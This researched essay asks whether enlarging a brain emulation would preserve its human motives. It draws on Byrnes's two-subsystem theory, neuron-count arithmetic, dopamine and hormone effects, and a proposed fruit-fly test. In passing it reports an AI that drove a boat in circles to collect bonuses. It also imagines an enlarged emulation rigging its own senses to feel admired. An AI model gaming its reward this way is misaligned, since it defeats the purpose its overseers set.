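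The cell atlases are also less direct evidence than the phrase "scaling laws" suggests, because they compare regions within a mouse's brain, and differences between regions may not predict what happens when a whole brain grows. Chen and Macosko's paper isn't an independent test of Byrnes's theory, since they thank him for inspiring the concept of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. The pattern in the atlases, which appeared in 2023, doesn't depend on his ideas, but their interpretation of it does.

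### How drives attach to learned ideas

Many human motives concern things that genes can't specify, such as careers and debts. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes tries to explain how these motives grow out of innate drives. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and that it starts out producing more or less random output.

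The steering subsystem has its own simple senses. When a dark shape expands overhead, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem makes the mouse run, even if it has never seen a bird of prey. Evolution couldn't have built this reaction on the visual cortex. A mouse's cortex may learn to recognize birds, but the neurons that do so differ from one mouse to the next, so genes can't connect them to the escape circuit in advance.

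Shame raises the same problem. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague may feel ashamed, though the hypothalamus has no representation of science or colleagues. Byrnes's proposed solution, described in the magazine Asterisk, is a set of circuits he calls thought assessors, which would be mostly in the striatum and related areas. Each would learn to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem from activity in the cortex.

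In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes applies the idea to social motives, but fear of spiders is a simpler example. A skittering spider sets off an innate detector in the brainstem, and the person becomes jittery. An assessor then strengthens its connections from the cortical neurons that were active at the time. In a simple version, the assessor predicts a reaction

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

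where each x is the activity of a cortical neuron and each w is the strength of its connection to the assessor. If the actual reaction is s, each connection changes by

η·(s − p)·x,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that a single neuron with an activity of 1 represents spiders, the innate reaction has a strength of 10 and η is 0.5. After three encounters, the prediction has risen from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Eventually the prediction alone is enough to set off the reaction, so the person gets jittery on hearing that there is a spider behind her.

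According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, people also have innate detectors for other people's faces and voices. Assessors learn to trigger the same response when someone thinks of an absent person. Byrnes suggests that the brain then briefly simulates what the other person feels, and that the steering subsystem makes a friend's pleasure rewarding. If the friend is pleased while thinking about you, the same circuit rewards you for being liked. He believes this drive to be liked is central to seeking status and following norms.

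In this model, an adult's motives depend on innate reactions and on the learned connections that trigger them. Copying the steering subsystem accurately would preserve the reactions, but the connections would survive only if the enlarged cortex still represented spiders, friends and promises in a way the assessors could use.

### Evidence for the model

Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't guarantee social drives, because some highly capable people seem to lack ordinary sympathy or guilt. He bases this partly on people he has known, but it fits the broader view that more capacity to learn neither creates nor removes social drives.

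The best animal evidence for learned assessors comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practices until its own song matches. During practice, some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note was closer to or further from the remembered song, so the reward depends on a comparison with something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals weaken and the bird stops correcting itself. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning. This arrangement would suit a brain that trains many assessors separately.

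Researchers have also learned more about the steering subsystem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek company. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that activity in the hypothalamus tracks the intensity and duration of states such as aggression.

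None of these studies shows that an assessor connects the idea of a colleague to human shame. Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the predictors, but calls his accounts of particular social drives speculative and at best oversimplified. Asterisk describes the theory as far from validated in its details and says that testing it would likely take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes suggests starting with the innate face detector, tracing where its fibers go and checking each destination for a signal that another person is present.

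The theory's claim that many basic drives are located in the hypothalamus and brainstem has fairly good support. Its account of how those drives become attached to learned ideas is plausible but largely untested, and the safety of an enlarged emulation depends heavily on whether that account is correct.

### Doubling the neurons

The measured human neuron counts show how much the kind of enlargement matters. The last column of the table is for a brain whose cortex has doubled and whose other parts have grown as they usually do across primates.

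| Billions of neurons | Human brain | Every part doubled | Only the cortex doubled | Cortex doubled, primate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 16 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Cerebellum | 69 | 138 | 69 | 133 |
| Rest of brain | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| Total | 86 | 172 | 102 | 166 |
| Cortical neurons per neuron in the rest of brain | 24 | 24 | 47 | 29 |

Engineers would probably be most tempted to double only the cortex, because that adds 16 billion neurons instead of 86 billion and puts them where much of human thinking happens. But it also produces a ratio of 47 to 1, far above the highest in the primate data, which is the bonnet macaque's 27 to 1. Evidence from existing primates is therefore a particularly poor guide to this enlargement.

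A higher ratio could give the cortex more influence over older structures. Suppose a neuron in the hypothalamus gets half its input from the cortex. If the cortex doubles and the new neurons send out as many fibers as the old ones, the cortical share rises from half to two-thirds. The engineer could prevent this by connecting the new neurons only to other cortical neurons.

Doubling every part keeps the ratios but still changes the wiring. If each neuron receives K synapses at random from a population of N neurons, the chance that any particular neuron connects to it is about

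K/N.

If the cortex's 16 billion neurons each formed 2,000 synapses at random, the chance that one given neuron connects to another would be about 1 in 8 million. Doubling the neurons while keeping 2,000 synapses each would make it 1 in 16 million. Real neurons connect mostly with their neighbors, so the actual chance is much higher at short distances, but it still halves if the new neurons mix evenly with the old ones.

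To keep the original chance that any two neurons are connected, the engineer has to give each neuron 4,000 synapses, which quadruples the total number. Each neuron then gets twice as much input, so it will fire too readily unless the engineer also halves the strength of each synapse.

Halving the chance that any two neurons connect isn't necessarily harmful. If an engineer copied the whole brain and added no connections between the two copies, the number of neurons would double and that chance would halve, but the result would be two people with the original motives and intelligence.

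The engineer could also split each neuron into two copies that receive the same inputs and send out signals at half strength. If a neuron with activity a used to contribute w·a to its neighbor, the two copies together contribute

(w/2)·a + (w/2)·a = w·a.

If each neuron is duplicated and each pair sends its neighbors the same total signal as the original neuron did, the emulation would at first think and want exactly what it did before. It would become more capable only as learning made the copies differ. The greater risk to its motives therefore comes from what the extra neurons later learn to do.

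### Dopamine, moods and hormones

Doubling only the cortex also dilutes its dopamine supply. The neurons that send dopamine to the cortex are in the midbrain, so they would not double. If their fibers have a total length L in a cortex of N neurons, the fiber length per cortical neuron falls from L/N to L/(2N). Doubling every part of the brain avoids this because it also doubles the dopamine neurons.

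The weaker supply might only slow learning, but it might also make rewards smaller, which could change the emulation's choices. Suppose seeing a friend has a reward of 10 and takes effort that counts as 6. If the reward is halved to 5, the visit is no longer worth the effort, and the emulation may seem to have stopped caring about the friend. The effect might be smaller, because much reward learning happens in the striatum, which would keep its full supply.

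Circuits in the steering subsystem may be sensitive to small errors in wiring. Nair and colleagues describe states such as aggression with a model called a line attractor, in which activity can settle at many different levels and stay there after the trigger has gone. In a simple version, neurons excite each other and so keep part of their activity going. If activity would fade in a time τ without this feedback, then with feedback of strength f it lasts for about

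τ / (1 − f).

When τ is a tenth of a second and f is 0.99, the state lasts 10 seconds. If f falls to 0.98, the state lasts 5 seconds, so an error of about 1% halves the duration of the anger. If f exceeds 1, the activity keeps growing until something else stops it. Doubling the neurons without changing the chance that any two connect or weakening the synapses would raise f from 0.99 to 1.98. Living brains presumably have ways to correct such imbalances, and an emulation might inherit them, but corrections that work for small errors could fail after a sudden doubling.

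Enlarging a brain could also disrupt its control of hormones. While a mother is nursing, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone into her blood, which makes her milk flow. If an engineer doubled the number of these neurons but simulated a body of the usual size, each pulse would contain about twice as much oxytocin. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* reports that the neurons coordinate partly through chemicals released from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. Researchers needed decades to reproduce this behavior in a model, and a rule about how many synapses to add would not account for it.

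Even an engineer who doubled every population of neurons would have to decide which connection strengths and hormone doses to adjust, and would need to understand the circuits to do that well.

### A changed picture of the world

Even if the engineer got all of this right, the emulation's drives could shift to different things. Suppose a man gets a warm feeling when he thinks of his daughter because 100 cortical neurons each contribute 0.1 to an assessor, for a total of 10. As the enlarged cortex learns, new neurons might take over the role of half of those 100. If the new neurons aren't yet connected to the assessor, the total falls to 5.

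Ordinary contact would probably repair the damage. Each time he saw his daughter, her face and voice would set off innate reactions, and the assessor would learn to use the new neurons. An old promise, or loyalty to a friend who has died, would get much less of this retraining. People keep their affections as their brains change over the years, so adding neurons slowly may be safer than doubling them all at once.

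Better understanding can redirect a drive even when its connections stay intact. A woman who gives to a charity because she pictures the people it helps may, after enlargement, notice that it helps almost nobody and give elsewhere. Most people would welcome this change. But she might also come to find ordinary humans slow and predictable, and spend her time with other enlarged emulations. Her innate response to the presence of another person could then attach mainly to those emulations. She might also care less about ordinary people's approval, since people tend to care most about the opinions of those they admire. Her sympathy and her wish to be liked could be as strong as ever, but would do less to protect ordinary humans.

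Chen and Macosko give an example of an old drive in new surroundings. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the migration no longer matches the plants' growth, although the drive has not changed. An emulation would have human drives in a world without real food, aging or childbirth, and these surroundings might matter as much as the size of its brain.

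More capacity to learn can make such a mismatch worse. Chen and Macosko mention an AI that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect bonuses, which earned it a higher score than finishing the race. Humans similarly satisfy a taste for nutritious food with refined sugar. An enlarged emulation might find more effective ways to do this, such as altering its own simulated senses to make itself feel admired.

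### Differences from brain evolution

Evolution had about a quarter of a million generations to change human motives after the split from chimpanzees, and it favored motives that helped their owners reproduce. A single emulation would not undergo such selection while engineers enlarged it, which is a reason to expect its motives to be preserved. Selection would occur if a company made many enlarged versions and kept the ones that worked hardest or complained least. Artificial selection can work quickly, as the Russian foxes bred for tameness show.

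A human child learns what to care about while the brain is still growing. An adult emulation would already have its basic attachments when its brain was enlarged and wouldn't form them again, which also makes its motives more likely to be preserved. But in childhood, the brain's connections have years to adjust to each other, and without those years the enlarged brain is more likely to work badly.

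An emulated adult also has commitments that a newborn ape or human lacks. If she noticed that she had stopped enjoying her friends' company, she could ask the engineers to restore an earlier copy of her. This makes her motives more likely to survive enlargement, especially if the change is slow enough for her to notice. She might not ask, though, if her values had changed and she preferred the new ones.

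Adding untrained neurons would make an enlarged brain less likely to keep its motives. An infant's neurons all learn together, but untrained neurons added to an adult brain could send meaningless signals into circuits that already work. Splitting existing neurons would reduce this risk, because the copies would start with the same connections as the originals.

Engineers can also choose the wiring directly. They could keep dopamine in proportion to the cortex, for example, or test a design on one copy before using it on another. Evolution depends on whatever mutations occur, and a mutation that enlarges the cortex may alter other organs too. However, natural selection eliminates animals whose brains work badly, over many generations and in many situations. An engineer's test might last a week and miss a fault that appears only when the emulation is grieving or under threat. Direct control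 therefore helps preserve motives only if the engineers know what to check.

Together, these differences make an enlarged emulation less likely to acquire new drives in the way human ancestors may have, but more likely to suffer damage to its existing motives. The ape comparison provides little information about such damage.

### Doubts about augmenting emulations

Augmentation, Bostrom's term for making a well-motivated mind more capable, also faces a practical objection. The 2026 memo questioning the value of brain emulation argues that other kinds of advanced AI will probably arrive first and be cheaper and easier to improve. Augmentation would then help only if everyone refrained from improving those systems, which the memo's author considers unlikely without a global moratorium.

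Hardware is another problem. By the memo's estimate, one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. Doubling the neurons would roughly double that number if each neuron kept the same number of synapses, and quadruple it if the chance of a connection between any two neurons stayed the same.

The memo's author also thinks that the effects of changing an emulation would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI that people had designed. The comparison with drugs that alter personality is less convincing as an argument against adding neurons. Such drugs change the brain's chemistry, which a careful enlargement would try to preserve, and a large increase in ability doesn't have to change motives as much. The comparison applies better to careless enlargement, such as doubling the cortex without increasing its dopamine supply.

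Byrnes worries about people who would change emulations on purpose. In *8 examples*, he imagines researchers who understand the brain's algorithms well enough to train a new emulation from scratch with ten times as many cortical neurons, which would raise the cortical ratio to about 237 to 1. They might also replace all its normal drives with a single drive to maximize a company's share price. In his model, the new drive would threaten human motives more directly than the larger cortex would, and training from scratch would also erase everything the original person had learned to value.

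He would therefore prefer an emulation that nobody could understand or modify, because people could then run copies of a kind and intelligent person but do little else with the emulation. He doubts that such an emulation is feasible. Augmentation poses a dilemma because what engineers need to know to enlarge a brain without harming its drives would also help them replace those drives.

People discussing these plans online have also worried that someone could emulate the cortex successfully but leave out much of the rest of the brain. The cortex is relatively uniform, and it is easier to check whether an emulation can solve a problem than whether it gets angry at the right moments. An emulation without working drives would lack what was supposed to make it trustworthy.

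Chen and Macosko's findings make this concern more serious. Many cell types in the steering subsystem are so rare that losing 30% of one might mean losing only a few hundred cells, which ordinary counting methods would miss. A group of 3,000 neurons would be about one in 29 million of the neurons in a human brain. An emulation could lack such a group and still pass nearly every test of memory and reasoning.

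### A test on an enlarged animal

Researchers could test directly whether enlarging a brain preserves its motives by emulating an animal, enlarging the emulation and comparing it with the original. Guppies bred for larger brains are calmer, but this might be due to other genes inherited along with those for brain size. Engineers could avoid this problem in an emulation by adding neurons and changing nothing else.

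A fruit fly would be a sensible first choice because it has a small brain and a distinct center for learning, the mushroom body. Researchers could double every population of neurons in one version and only the mushroom body in another. Splitting neurons should make no difference at first, so the researchers would let both versions learn for a while and give an unenlarged copy the same experience.

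Most of the tests should measure what the fly wants. For example, researchers could add increasing amounts of something bitter to sugar until the fly refuses it half the time. They could repeat this when the fly is hungry and when it is full, and also test how readily it courts a mate or flees from a looming shadow. A separate test of how fast it learns to associate a smell with food would show whether the extra neurons had improved its abilities. If the fly with the enlarged brain learned faster but accepted the same amount of bitterness for the same sugar, that would be good evidence that enlargement had preserved its motives.

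Each fly would serve as its own control, which makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose researchers emulate 20 flies, and enlargement raises their tolerance for bitterness by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 4/√20, or about 0.9, so the change is a little more than twice the standard error and probably real. Twenty copies of a single fly would not be enough, because the result might depend on something peculiar to that fly.

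The test would also need a control for behavior that doesn't come from the emulated brain. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body in *The digital sphinx*. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked like a real fly. Researchers who test an enlarged fly brain should therefore put a scrambled version through the same procedure. If the scrambled version also seeks sugar and avoids bitterness, the same behavior in the enlarged brain would be weak evidence about the fly's drives.

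### How far emulation had come by 2026

No emulation was good enough for this test by late 2026. Researchers had mapped the brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. But these maps mainly show which neurons connect. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that they omit the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. One widely used model gives every neuron the same properties and calculates the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain.

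In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and showed it walking to food, cleaning its antennae and eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the simulation combines existing models of the brain, visual system and body. A few neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body guide controllers that had already learned to imitate fly movements. The company acknowledges that internal states, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. Its head of engineering, Philip Shiu, told The Transmitter that the simulation isn't a full copy of a fly (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*).

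A more realistic body model followed in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a virtual fly in which researchers linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. This is better evidence of realistic movement, but it doesn't show that the fly has anything like hunger.

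The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that models still largely omit neuromodulators and that the field has no standard way to judge whether an emulation is faithful. Both gaps are especially serious for a test of motives. For example, if an emulated fly's response to sugar never depends on hunger, researchers can't use the emulation to test whether enlarging the brain changes hunger.

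Researchers could run a simpler experiment by doubling the neurons in the existing fly model, once keeping the number of synapses per neuron fixed and once keeping fixed the chance that any two neurons connect. They could then check whether stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons still activates the neurons that extend the mouthparts. This would show whether an innate circuit keeps working after each kind of doubling, but because the model doesn't learn, researchers couldn't use it to find out what its drives would later become attached to.
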